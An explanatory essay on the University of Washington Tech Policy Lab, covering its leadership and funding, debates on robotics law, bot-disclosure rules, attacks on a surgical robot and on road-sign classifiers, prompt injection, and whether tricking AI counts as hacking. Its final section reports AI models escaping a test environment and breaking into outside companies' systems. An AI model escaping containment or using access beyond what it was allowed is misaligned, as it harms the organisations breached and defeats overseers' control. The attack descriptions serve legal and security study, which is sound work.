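# The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab and its work on robotics and AI law

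## What is the Tech Policy Lab, and how does it work?

The Tech Policy Lab is a research group at the University of Washington in Seattle that studies new technologies and the rules that might govern them. Three professors founded it in September 2013 with a $1.7 million gift from Microsoft. They were Ryan Calo, a lawyer; Batya Friedman, an information scientist; and Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher. The lab has studied subjects from Bitcoin to automated farming, but it often returns to robots and artificial intelligence (AI).

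Much of that work concerns autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose their own actions within a task, without a person directing each step. A driverless car is the usual example. Many of these systems depend on machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from large sets of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Legislators may have to write laws about these systems with little idea of how they work, and the engineers who build them may know just as little about which laws apply.

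The founders wanted to address both kinds of ignorance. When the Tech Policy Lab (2013) announced its launch, Calo said that policymakers can lack the technical knowledge they need. Friedman said that technology moves ahead quickly while lawmakers try to catch up, and she wanted to know how technology and law could develop together. Kohno observed that computer scientists, legal scholars and social scientists very rarely work on the same problem in one lab. The lab therefore brings together three schools. Lawyers can identify which rules affect a device, and computer scientists can test what it does, including under attack. Friedman's field studies the people the device affects, and she brought value sensitive design, a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology.

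The launch announcement listed online privacy, piracy, big data, public records and wearable computers as planned areas of work, but not robots. The lab took up robotics during its first year, through an undergraduate class on personal drones, a session of five-minute talks by young robotics researchers, and Calo's own writing.

The augmented reality project that the founders previewed at the launch gives a fair idea of how a team works. Augmented reality lays digital images or sounds over what a person perceives. According to Tech Policy Lab's *The Lab's First Year* (2014), two doctoral students in computer science, Franziska Roesner and Tamara Denning, wrote a technical overview while Bryce Newell, a doctoral student in the Information School, led the legal work. Over six months they exchanged memos and debated them with Calo and Kohno. The project produced a workshop paper in 2014 and,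 after panels of outsiders had criticised the draft, a white paper for policymakers in 2015. Calo took the white paper's recommendations to a Senate committee in November 2016.

### Who runs it

The three founders share the leadership equally, though that may not have been the original plan. Microsoft (2013) announced that Calo was the first director, that Friedman and Kohno were associate directors, and that the top post would rotate. The lab already called all three "founding directors" in its own announcement, and in later reports it describes a "co-equal" leadership with one director from each school. The plan may have changed, or Microsoft may have been mistaken.

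The directors set the research agenda and take part in every project. Faculty associates are professors who lead or join particular teams. The Tech Policy Lab now lists nine, including the linguist Emily M. Bender, the urban planning scholar Jan Whittington, and Roesner, who is now a professor at Washington. Students from across the university join teams alongside faculty from other departments. Computer scientists can also bring legal questions from their research to law students through a standing arrangement.

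The directors keep the lab small on purpose. Tech Policy Lab's *Looking Back Moving Forward* (2019) gives "Small is beautiful" as the guiding principle and counts ten faculty members and 17 students over the previous year. The lab aims to take on a few technologies that are close to wide use, could affect a great many people, and have not yet drawn much research. Friedman gave a more personal reason for staying small in Tech Policy Lab's *Welcome Aylin Caliskan as new TPL co-director* (2024). Other centres measure success by headcount and budget, she said, but the three founders preferred doing research to administering a larger staff. The drawback is that the lab depends heavily on a handful of people who get along, and Friedman put "chemistry" above everything else in the choice of her successor.

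That successor, Aylin Caliskan, became co-director on January 1, 2024. She is a computer scientist in the Information School who studies how machine-learning systems pick up social biases from their data, and she was already working with each of the founders. Friedman stayed through that summer to hand over. She is now emerita, which means she has retired but keeps her title.

Kohno has left the University of Washington for Georgetown University in Washington, D.C., but he still co-directs the lab, according to his Georgetown profile, Center for Digital Ethics' *Yoshi Kohno*. Georgetown University's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown* gives his first day as August 1. The year was 2025, since a notice Georgetown published in early 2026, after his election as a fellow of the Association for Computing Machinery, says he arrived "last August". In September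 2026 the Tech Policy Lab reported a study by Kohno and colleagues at both universities on how misleading AI-generated summaries distort people's memories. The lab's list of people, however, still describes him as a University of Washington professor. Since his move, the lab no longer quite has one director from each founding school, because Calo and Caliskan hold only courtesy appointments in the University of Washington's computer science school.

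### Policymakers, scholars and students

On May 24, 2016 the lab and the law school hosted the first public workshop on AI that the White House held anywhere. The University of Washington's *UW to host first of four White House public workshops* (2016) promised a session on law and policy, with officials from the White House science office among the speakers. (There turned out to be five workshops, by the government's later count.)

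Hardly anyone there wanted to regulate AI yet. Ed Felten, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, said the government was nowhere near regulating it broadly, according to MIT Technology Review's *What to Do When a Robot Is the Guilty Party* (2016). Calo said the aim was for government to use other means, such as coordination between agencies and its power as a buyer. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also thought regulation premature, but he insisted that people must answer for what their robots do. Some speakers went further. Several academics backed an "information fiduciary" rule, under which anyone who collects large amounts of data and uses AI would owe a legal duty of good faith. Bryant Walker Smith of the University of South Carolina wanted each maker of driverless cars to argue publicly that its vehicles were safe, and then to keep monitoring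 them.

Five months later, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the report that followed the workshops. The council advised that when a risk falls under existing regulation, officials should first ask whether the existing rules already address it. That advice fits the mood at the Seattle workshop, but Felten co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report, so the agreement is weak evidence that the workshop changed anyone's mind.

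Calo has also testified before the US Senate four times, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *10 Years of Impact* (2025). Two of those appearances drew on the lab's own materials. One was the 2016 hearing on augmented reality, and by the lab's own account, its white paper "formed the basis" of that hearing. The other was a hearing on using data to fight the coronavirus, which the committee conducted entirely in writing.

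University of Washington School of Law's *Professor Ryan Calo Speaks Before U.S. Senate* reproduces his full statement from July 2024. Calo argued that AI makes an existing privacy problem worse. Companies want ever more personal data to train their systems. They can infer private facts from harmless-looking ones, as Target did when it worked out from shopping habits which customers were pregnant. They can also use what they know to charge each customer the most that person will pay. Calo asked Congress for a comprehensive privacy law that limits how much data companies may collect and keep. To address the complaint that led to the lab's founding, he also asked Congress to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which for twenty years had given it its own source of technical advice.

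It is not clear how far such testimony represents the lab. The chair welcomes Calo as the lab's co-director in the official record, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, but Calo says in his written statement that the views in it are his own. Students have still helped with testimony, including María P. Ángel, who worked on the coronavirus testimony while she was a research assistant at the lab.

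The main meeting place for scholars is We Robot, an annual conference on the law and policy of robots. The lab hosted it in 2015 and, with MIT and Boston University, in 2022, and one of the lab's directors always sits on the steering committee. In *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025), the lab claims that it and the university have together sponsored the conference every year since it began in 2012, but the lab did not exist in 2012, so the earliest support must have come from the university. We Robot brings lawyers together with people who build robots, and the programme has included demonstrations of machines as well as discussion of papers. At the 2014 meeting, Calo presented the paper on robots and internet law that became his best-known contribution to the lab's work on robotics.

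Teaching began with that drone class. The lab bought camera drones for 28 undergraduates, who worked in teams to study how drones might be used and how they might affect privacy, safety and solitude. One team looked at drones for people with poor sight, another at drones that attack home wireless networks. The lab later turned this kind of exercise into course modules on drones, AI, household devices and peer-to-peer sharing, and by 2019 it had used them to teach more than 500 Washington students. The lab also holds a weekly discussion, usually with 10 to 15 students, where it hands out three news articles and people from different fields explain the issues to each other. In 2026 Calo and the lab's executive director, Alex Bolton, were teaching an undergraduate course on technology ethics, policy and law.

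Former members have gone to the Federal Trade Commission, the American Civil Liberties Union, university faculties and many technology companies. Katherine Pratt, an electrical engineer who wrote her dissertation on the security of brain-computer interfaces, spent six months working on technology policy in Congress after Calo introduced her to the founder of a fellowship programme. She now works at Microsoft, the lab's founding donor, where she attacks AI models to find security flaws and other harms before outsiders do. Stephanie Ballard, another former student, is a director in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and turns regulations and research into requirements for the company's engineers. Both are the kind of technologist the founders hoped to train, one who knows policy, and they are two of the three alumni the lab chose to profile in its ten-year report.

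### Microsoft's money

Microsoft said publicly that it made the founding gift so the lab would advise lawmakers on cybersecurity, consumer privacy and online censorship, and strengthen the standing of the university and the state on these issues. Microsoft itself has a great deal at stake in all three. Later funders include the City of Seattle, the National Science Foundation, the MacArthur, Knight and Hewlett foundations, and the chipmaker Qualcomm. The lab lists its funders without amounts, but some amounts are public. In 2024 the lab reported a $125,000 fellowship from the Siegel Family Endowment for one of its postdoctoral researchers.

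From the start, the lab has accepted corporate and other private donations only as unrestricted gifts, with no contract and no promised results. Government and foundation grants follow their own procedures. In its *Roundup* of technology news at the time, Xconomy called Microsoft's gift "no-strings".

The rule forbids instructions and deliverables, but a gift that comes with neither can still influence a research agenda. A company can choose to support scholars whose interests already suit it. Scholars who hope for a second gift may avoid subjects that would embarrass the donor. Contact between donors and scholars matters too, since people who meet often tend to agree on which problems are important.

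The lab and Microsoft have met often. The company's press team helped attract an audience to the lab's launch, where Microsoft's general counsel and head of research spoke. A few months later, a student at the lab presented early findings on big data to one of Microsoft's security policy teams, and by that summer he was an intern in the company's security division. The lab and Microsoft have since run a workshop together on privacy complaints. The rule also covers only the lab's own funds. One of the lab's directors was on a team that won a research competition run by Facebook in 2021, and Calo told the Senate that he occasionally advises companies.

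The lab says that faculty interest alone drives its research. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the lab's reports describe the projects that went ahead and not the ones the directors passed over. Calo's 2024 testimony suggests that Microsoft's donations have not bought silence about regulation, since the privacy law he asked for would bind Microsoft along with everyone else. The testimony is less helpful for judging whether donations affect which companies and questions get attention. Calo's examples of corporate misconduct that day included Facebook, Amazon, General Motors and Uber but not Microsoft, though the others may simply have been better examples.

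## Do robots and AI need laws of their own?

The paper that Calo took to We Robot in 2014 begins with the internet, which upset some old legal assumptions when it reached the public in the 1990s. A shop in one state could now sell to customers in every other state, or defraud them, and courts had to decide which state's judges had power over it. Scholars built a new field, cyberlaw, around such questions. In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) argued that many of those questions now had answers, or at least familiar positions, and that robots were about to unsettle the law again in different ways.

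Calo defines a robot as an artificial system that senses the world, processes what it senses and acts on the world. A laptop with a camera senses and processes its surroundings but does not act on them. A remote-controlled car acts, but its operator does the processing. Acting is the hardest part to define. Calo counts a system as acting when it changes its surroundings directly, not when it merely gives people information. Some cases remain unclear. He imagines a room where a projected figure walks about, talks with visitors and orders takeaway food on credit, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to deny that this system acts.

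In his view, three qualities set robots apart from the computers and networks that go into them. Embodiment means robots act physically on the world, so faulty software can injure people. Emergence is useful behaviour that nobody could predict in detail. Social valence is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were living agents.

### A lost manuscript and a broken wrist

If a word processor crashes and destroys a novelist's only copy of a manuscript, the novelist would probably lose in court, even if the software company was entirely at fault. Tort law lets people sue over injuries and other wrongs, but under its economic loss doctrine, people who lose only money can generally recover only what their contract allows, and software contracts tend to allow little. Courts have applied this rule to lost data even when the data was plainly valuable. Calo thinks they did so because early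 computers crashed often and ran programs from many companies, and judges did not want to sort out who was to blame each time.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 separately protects internet companies. It bars courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of what its users post, so Facebook is not liable when one user defrauds another there. Section 230 would not protect the maker of the word processor, because that company wrote the faulty code itself.

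If the novelist had a robot at home, an app that another company wrote and sold through the robot manufacturer's app store might swing the robot's arm into a visitor and break her wrist. The economic loss doctrine would no longer apply, because her injury would be physical. Section 230 probably would not help the manufacturer either, because her claim would not concern anything the manufacturer published, and the free speech concerns behind the statute have little to do with a robot's movements. Calo expects that Congress would find it hard to give robot makers a similar immunity.

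She could still lose, because strict product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, generally covers only tangible products, and the app's author could argue that code is not one. Calo cites a mushroom encyclopedia that was wrong about which mushrooms were poisonous but did not count as a defective product. He leaves open whether robot software would be treated the same way, though courts have let people sue when software glitches caused physical injuries.

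Making the manufacturer pay also has a drawback, because a company that is liable for every outside developer's mistakes may stop letting outsiders write code for its robots. Calo thinks robotics needs that openness as much as the internet did. In earlier work he had proposed protecting the makers of open robots from liability for what users do with them.

Emergence makes the visitor's case harder. If the robot learned the arm movement and nobody wrote it into the app, there may be nobody legally to blame for the visitor's broken wrist. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the defendant should have foreseen the harm, and most crimes require a guilty state of mind. Some of Calo's examples already existed, such as a bot (an automated program) that the artist Darius Kazemi had built to buy random things on Amazon. Calo asks what should happen if it bought something illegal. He prefers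 "emergence" to "autonomy" because he thinks it is misleading to describe robots as deciding or intending anything.

Social valence complicates the law because the law mostly divides the world into people and things. One American soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. Courts will often compensate someone hurt while rescuing a person, but not someone hurt while rescuing a possession. Calo asks whether this distinction is still fair when people's attachment to a robot is predictable. A robot in the home might also intrude on people's privacy without recording anything, just by making them feel watched.

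### Calo's case for treating robots as exceptional

Calo concludes from these strains that robotics is legally exceptional, meaning that the law or its institutions will have to change systematically to preserve their current balance of values. A technology that required only a few new statutes would not qualify. Railways would qualify because they helped make negligence the usual test of who pays for an accident, as would radio because it led to a new federal agency.

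Calo suggests three possible changes to the law for robots. Criminal law might add a minor offence for putting a dangerous machine into use if it then causes the harm it was capable of, even though nobody intended that harm. Tort law might focus less on whether anyone could foresee a particular injury and more on keeping the overall risk tolerable, as regulators already do with pollution and finance. The government might also need a robotics agency. Calo admits that the whole project involves guesswork.

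An older objection to cyberlaw also applies to robots and AI. In 1996 Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, told a conference on internet law that its subject was like "the law of the horse". He argued that people buy horses, vets treat them, and horses kick people, but a course that collected the horse cases would be shallow and would miss the principles that connect them to other cases. Calo answers that a technology deserves separate study when it upsets the same assumption in several areas of law. A machine whose behavior nobody can foresee creates problems in criminal law, injury claims and libel, and a solution in one area may help in the others. I think this is a good argument for a course or a conference, but a weaker one for new laws.

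The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow made a sharper objection in *The Guardian* in 2014. He could not think of a legal principle that would apply to robots and not be just as useful for computers. Calo replied in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) that robots can hurt people physically, and that a company that escapes liability for a Facebook app would probably not escape it if a drone app injured someone. Calo is probably right, but Doctorow could agree. The economic loss doctrine depends on the kind of harm, so if an ordinary computer controlled a boiler and the boiler exploded, the doctrine would not stop the injured person from suing either. Robots will expose software companies to such suits far more often, which matters a great deal to the companies but does not require a new legal principle.

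Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, challenged the idea of essential qualities. In *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) argued that what seems essential about a technology depends on how people happen to use it and on existing law. Thirty years ago, people might have said that the essential thing about a mobile phone was that it could make calls away from home, but calls are now a small part of what people do with phones. Existing law matters because, for example, lawyers notice that robots can injure people because judges and Congress had earlier limited liability for other kinds of digital harm. Balkin also argued against separating robots sharply from AI programs. A trading program can wreck a market without touching anyone, and in the film *Her* a man falls in love with an operating system.

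Balkin agreed with Calo that emergence was a real problem and gave further reasons. Many people contribute to a robot's code, and updates keep changing it, so it can be very hard to say whose mistake caused an accident. He also expected people to be opportunistic, taking credit when their machines made something valuable and blaming unpredictability when the machines did damage. In place of social valence, he proposed a "substitution effect", in which people let machines stand in for humans or animals, but only for some purposes. This covers both the soldier's affection for his robot and an employer's decision to replace workers with machines because machines do not join unions, which has little to do with mistaking a machine for something alive.

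Balkin has turned out to be right about the line between robots and AI. Chatbots produce text that their makers did not anticipate, people confide in them and grow attached to them, and software agents can act on a person's behalf, all without a body. Calo's own later work on bots includes two early examples. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot Eliza, which imitated a therapist, drew such personal confessions from students that he wrote a book criticising this use of computers. In 2016, Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay began posting Nazi abuse within hours of its launch, although nobody had programmed it to. In his 2015 article, Calo also discussed trading algorithms and automated tweets, but he expected the most acute problems to come from machines that are both unpredictable and physical. So far, programs without bodies have raised many of the same questions, and having a body matters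 mainly for deciding who pays for injuries.

Calo's forecast about AI was wrong. In 2015 he saw little reason to expect AI to approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future, and he cited philosophers who doubted that machines could ever think like people. AI systems now match or beat skilled people at a good deal of programming and mathematics. The mistake weakens his argument less than one might expect, because he deliberately based it on machines that already existed or soon would. But it does affect two issues he set aside. The first is machine intent. It is harder to dismiss all talk of it now that a program can write out a plan and then spend hours carrying it out. The second is a puzzle about conscious machines. A machine with the right to reproduce and the right to vote could copy itself until it won every election, so which right should it lose? Calo thought such problems were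 entirely different in kind from the ones he was writing about. Recent progress in AI doesn't show that machines are conscious, but there is now less reason to assume that the question can wait.

Balkin predicted that much later research would start from Calo's account. His own reply is some evidence for this, since it discusses the three qualities one by one even as it rejects the idea behind them. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone later built a framework for AI law on the same qualities. The qualities have been useful to other scholars, including some who do not accept that they are essential to robots, though this is a more modest achievement than getting courts or legislatures to treat robots as exceptional. Calo returned to the broader question of method in his 2025 book, *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach*.

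### A federal commission for robots

Calo set out his plan for an agency in a 2014 paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, D.C. The paper opens with Toyota drivers who said their cars had sped up on their own. The federal road safety agency could not tell whether software was to blame, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared the software in 2011. Calo thought the government could not keep borrowing NASA's engineers whenever a car seemed to malfunction.

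States made mistakes too. Nevada passed the first driverless car law in 2011, but its definition of an autonomous vehicle was so broad that it covered ordinary cars with automatic braking. The state had to repeal and replace the definition.

The Federal Robotics Commission would start small, with a handful of engineers working alongside experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research and advise other agencies, legislators and courts. It would not make rules at first, and Calo thought a general enforcement regime for robots would be highly undesirable so early on. He conceded that existing bodies, such as the White House science office, could do some of the work, but he wanted the beginnings of an agency in place in case robots became as important as cars or trains. He accepted that it might one day regulate them.

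The libertarian magazine Reason warned in *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* that bureaucratic precedent was against the commission remaining the advisory body Calo intended. His own paper gives the worry some support, since one of his models, the Federal Radio Commission, grew into the much larger Federal Communications Commission.

Congress has not created a robotics commission, but the Tech Policy Lab suggests that the paper helped lead to the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. In its ten-year report, the Lab describes the paper as introducing the idea of a federal advisory committee for AI. It then mentions a 2018 roundtable at another tech policy centre about an AI office or commission, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the committee's launch in 2022.

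The events did happen in that order, but the lab offers almost no other evidence. It does not name anyone who drafted the act and had read Calo's paper, or say that the roundtable influenced Congress. Its description of the paper is also inaccurate. Calo asked for a standalone agency with its own technical staff and research money, which is much more than an advisory committee. His broader point, that the government needed better advice about these machines, may have helped create a favourable climate. But many others were saying the same about AI by 2020, and I would not credit the paper with the committee on this evidence.

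### Bots and free speech

After reports that Russian bots had spread disinformation during the 2016 election, some legislators wanted to require every bot to disclose that it was not human. *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) examined whether such laws would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech from the government. Madeline Lamo was then a fellow at the lab.

Lamo and Calo found three problems with requiring bots to disclose that they are bots, even though such a rule doesn't restrict what a bot can say or require its operator to be named. First, a blanket rule goes well beyond the harms that are supposed to justify it. A law meant to stop election interference would also apply to a bot that replies to every tweet about a disputed scene in *Star Wars* to insist that Han Solo shot first. Second, someone whom the authorities wrongly accuse of running a secret bot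 may have to prove that a human wrote the posts, and the easiest way to do that is to reveal who they are. This is a serious problem because the Constitution protects anonymous speech. Third, Lamo and Calo feared that private companies and foreign governments could use the systems set up for disclosure to censor bots.

They did not oppose all regulation, but they wanted legislators to apply existing laws creatively, address specific harms one at a time, and think about enforcement before passing new laws. In an opinion piece for BuzzFeed News, Calo and Lamo suggested that government might do better to hold platforms accountable for doing too little about bots.

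California was writing its own law on bots at the time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) analysed an early version for a hearing in April. That version covered anyone who used an undisclosed bot to communicate online with people in California and meant to mislead them. It would also have required platforms to accept reports of violations, respond quickly, and report regularly to the state's attorney general.

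The bill was much narrower by the end of the summer. In the August 24 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), the ban applied only to bots that deceive people to encourage a sale or influence a vote. That day's amendments also limited it to sites with at least ten million monthly American visitors. They changed the definition of a bot from an automated account designed to behave like a person's to one where all or substantially all of the posts or actions did not come from a person. The bill no longer required platforms to handle complaints, and it expressly placed no duty on their service providers. It became law on September 28.

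The lab says that the article "appears to have resulted in changes" to the bill. Most of the changes fit the article's advice. The final law dealt with particular harms, and without a complaints system there was less risk that platforms would remove human speech or make people prove who they were. The changes fit the opinion piece less well, because it argued for giving platforms more responsibility and the final law gave them less.

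Only earlier versions of the article could have influenced the California law, because the published version came out in 2019 and describes the law as already passed. Lamo and Calo had discussed a draft at We Robot in 2018. But others were also pressing for changes to the bill, which complicates the lab's claim. On May 21, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the sponsor that his bill raised serious First Amendment concerns and urged him to withdraw it until he had fixed them (EFF 2018). The Senate amended the bill four days later, according to the list of drafts in LegiScan's *CA SB1001* (2018).

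The lab's influence and EFF's may not be separate. Lamo and Calo thank EFF for engaging with their work, so their ideas could have reached the legislature through EFF, or EFF could have shaped the article. I suspect the lab contributed something to the changes, probably alongside others making similar arguments. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger word than the lab's own "appears".

Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, opposed the final version of the law six days after the last amendments, though it praised the sponsor for taking up the problem. *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, was more favourable, calling the law narrowly tailored and a possible template for others. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the *Houston Law Review*, recommended widening the commercial part so that the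 law would look less like a restriction on political speech.

Calo still raises doubts of his own in Stanford CIS's *A California law now means chatbots have to disclose they’re not human*, where he asks how anyone can tell when a bot is proposing a sale or influencing an election, and whether people who run political or commercial bots will keep quiet to be safe. A bot's purpose is especially hard to determine when it writes things its owner did not expect.

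## What happens when someone tricks an autonomous system?

Outsiders can also make machines do unexpected things. Kohno, the computer security researcher among the lab's founders, has spent much of his career studying how. After helping expose weaknesses in cars and heart implants, he worked on two studies in the lab's early years, one of a surgical robot and one of software that reads road signs. Anti-hacking law fits the attack on the robot well but fits the attack on the signs badly.

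### Hijacking a surgical robot

The Raven II is a two-armed research robot that a surgeon controls from a console, possibly from far away over the internet. A person directs every movement, so it is not autonomous, but an attacker who took control could badly hurt a patient. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) had twenty engineering students use the robot to move rubber blocks across a pegboard, a simplified version of a standard test for surgeons. Meanwhile, the researchers interfered with the messages between the console and the robot.

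Delaying the messages by a fraction of a second made the task take about five times as long on average, though the paper gives times for only three students. Students coped better with altered commands, adapting within about a second and a half even when the arms' movements were inverted, but combinations of changes made them drop blocks or set off the emergency stop. The researchers could also shut the operator out and control the robot themselves, or make surgery impossible by repeatedly triggering the emergency stop, which is meant to protect patients.

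The takeover worked because the robot accepted commands from any source, which Bonaci and colleagues attributed to an oversight by its developers. Encrypting the messages and checking who sent them would prevent many of the attacks. In their test, encryption used about three megabytes of extra memory and no noticeable processing power. Protecting the robot's video is harder because there is so much of it and the surgeon needs to see it without delay. The study involved one research model and no surgeons or patients, so it shows a weakness that could affect remote surgery but gives little indication of the risk in hospitals.

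### Stickers on a stop sign

The road-sign study used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a machine-learning system misreads them, often in ways people barely notice. Researchers had known since 2013 that changing a few pixels in a digital image could make software mislabel it. Real objects are harder to alter in this way because an attacker cannot control what is behind a road sign, the camera's distance and angle keep changing, and printers cannot reproduce every colour.

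In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues searched for a single pattern that would fool an image classifier across many views of the same sign. They confined the pattern to patches that resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring. The lab helped fund the study.

The team built two image classifiers, programs that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of categories. One was trained to recognize 17 common American road signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly. In the laboratory, the team put black and white stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. The team then filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 mph. The classifier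 made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they checked. It classified an unaltered stop sign correctly throughout.

The second classifier was trained on German road signs, with American stop signs replacing the German ones. Stickers caused it to classify a stop sign as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the laboratory photographs and 87.5% of the frames from the car. The method also worked on a widely used classifier that the team had not built, which misidentified a microwave with one sticker on it as a phone in nine out of ten photographs.

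The conditions behind these high rates favoured the attacker. The team had full access to the classifiers' inner workings and cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. With random cropping, the rate of intended wrong answers fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second. Some laboratory successes were also narrow. From one position, the first classifier scored the speed limit at 37% and the stop sign at 31%.

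More importantly, the road-sign team did not test a self-driving car. Such a car has to find a sign in a busy scene before it can read it, and it finds the sign with a different kind of program, called a detector. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu and colleagues (2017) tested that step using data the road-sign team had shared, and found that the altered signs did not fool standard detectors. The road-sign team replied that an improved version of its method did fool a detector.

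Later tests on commercial cars partly support both sides. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that some published attacks worked every time against a particular function in a particular system, but success rates across commercial systems were much lower than the academic results suggested. One likely reason is that these systems tend to store a sign once they have recognised it, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to keep the car from recognising it throughout its approach.

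The problem now extends from pictures to text. A language model takes in its owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form, so a web page or an email can contain instructions that the model then follows. Roesner described an early, related trick in the Tech Policy Lab's *Is tricking a robot hacking?* (2024), the transcript of a panel discussion. She and her colleagues had studied plugins for ChatGPT, small add-ons that the model chose between by reading their descriptions. One description included an instruction, in capital letters, to always use that plugin for travel questions. By December 2025, OpenAI was saying that this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, would probably never be fully solved. Such attacks can do more harm now that people give AI systems access to their accounts and let them act on their own.

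### Is it hacking?

Someone who takes over the Raven II's communications has plainly got into a computer system without permission, but someone who puts stickers on a road sign has not touched a computer at all. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked whether American law would treat the two alike. Three of the paper's five authors had worked on the road-sign study.

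The main American anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. By popular account, it exists because President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The act covers outsiders who intentionally access a computer without authorization and insiders who exceed their authorized access. It also covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, information, code or command and so intentionally damages a computer without authorization. The act protects almost any computer connected to the internet. In most cases it also requires some further harm, such as $5,000 in damage, an injury or a threat to public safety.

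In the most useful precedent, a gambler found that pressing the buttons of an electronic poker machine in a particular order made it declare him the winner. A federal court in Nevada declined to treat this as hacking because he had not bypassed any security measure. That suggests tricking a machine is legal under the CFAA as long as nobody breaks in. But the decision is unpublished, which limits its force, and other courts have read the act broadly. One applied it to a man who jammed a police radio system, and another to a man who sent thousands of emails to a single address.

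Calo and colleagues then imagined harder cases. In one, the founder of a driverless car company alters stop signs near a rival's plant, and one of the rival's cars misses a stop sign and hits another vehicle. A prosecutor could say that the founder sent the car false "information" and endangered the public. His lawyer could reply that the car's camera is meant to read signs and that the founder bypassed no security. In another case, teenagers corrupt a lender's crowd-sourced training data, using only the system's own form, by submitting many pictures of skateboarding labelled as cautious behaviour. One of them, a keen skateboarder, then gets a loan and defaults.

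Under a broad reading, the act would apply to the founder, but it might also apply to people protecting their privacy. A traveller who wears make-up to fool face recognition at an airport is also feeding a computer misleading images. Since that computer belongs to the government and serves a security purpose, prosecutors would not need to show further harm. Calo told the 2024 panel that the traveller would automatically be guilty of a misdemeanour.

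A narrow reading of the CFAA would spare the traveller but might leave manufacturers with too little reason to make their products hard to fool. The CFAA imposes no liability for designing a vulnerable product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does pursue companies with poor security, but it has usually treated poor security as a failure to keep intruders out. If tricking a product is not hacking, a company whose product is very easy to trick may have broken no rule.

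This dilemma is less severe than it looks because its two halves involve different laws. The paper points out that the FTC could treat poor resistance to known tricks as an unfair business practice without anyone deciding that the tricks are hacking. Congress could then keep the criminal law narrow and still hold manufacturers responsible. The paper recommends roughly this approach. It suggests clarifying the CFAA to restrain prosecutors, protecting research into how well AI systems resist attack, and encouraging companies to build sturdier products, perhaps through FTC scrutiny.

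Speakers at the 2024 panel, which the lab held with EFF and another university group, disagreed about what to do with the act. Calo said Congress needed to revisit it, and he wanted an explicit exception for researchers. Cindy Cohn of EFF preferred to say that tricking a computer never exceeds anyone's authority. "Trick away, my friends, because that's how we get better stuff," she said. Calo asked whether she would like to defend a kid who altered a stop sign and caused a pile-up of autonomous cars in San Francisco. She answered that there were ways to make that illegal without calling it hacking.

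Cohn's argument is the stronger one. Tampering with a stop sign is wrong because it endangers people, whether the driver is a person or a computer, and laws against endangering people do not threaten the traveller in make-up. Unlike Calo's exception, however, her approach would not help researchers who need to break into a system to test it. The threat to researchers is real. Another panellist, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews, pointed out that OpenAI had accused *The New York Times* of hacking when the newspaper used tens of thousands of queries to show that ChatGPT could reproduce its articles.

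The Supreme Court had already narrowed one part of the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the phrase refers to entering files, folders or databases that are off limits to the user, not to having a bad motive. It left open whether a written policy can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

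The ruling should help people who get surprising answers out of an AI system they have permission to use. Its effect is less clear if those answers contain private training data, since a prosecutor could argue that the data itself was off limits. The ruling does not settle the stop-sign case, which depends mostly on the separate provision about causing damage. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. This gives researchers some of the protection Calo wanted but does not stop companies from suing them.

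### When the AI does the breaking in

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

This was undoubtedly hacking in the traditional sense, but it is much less clear who the hacker was. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note to clients, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) asked whether the CFAA covers a company whose model broke in without being told to. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in AFP's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), said that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had done it. But the act requires intent, and Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah doubted that courts were ready to find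 intent in anything that is not human.

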